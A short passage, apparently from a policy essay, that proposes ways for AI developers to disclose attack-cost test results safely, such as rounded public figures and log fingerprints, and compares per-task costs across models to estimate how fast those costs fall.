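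Detailed cost reports could help attackers decide what is worth trying, so developers could give the full figures to a government institute and publish rounded ones. Anthropic's dashboard lists a digital fingerprint of each flaw long before the details are safe to release. A developer could publish fingerprints of its test logs in the same way, so that outsiders could later check that it hadn't left out the failures.

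Repeating the same tests every few months would also measure how fast costs fall. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, equivalent to a 15-fold fall in a year. But Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, equivalent to a 9,000-fold fall in a year. No trend could continue at that rate, so the second comparison probably reflects DeepSeek's unusually low prices. A government would need a series of such tests, covering harder tasks and counting failures, to judge whether its next adaptation buffer is likely to last six months or two years.
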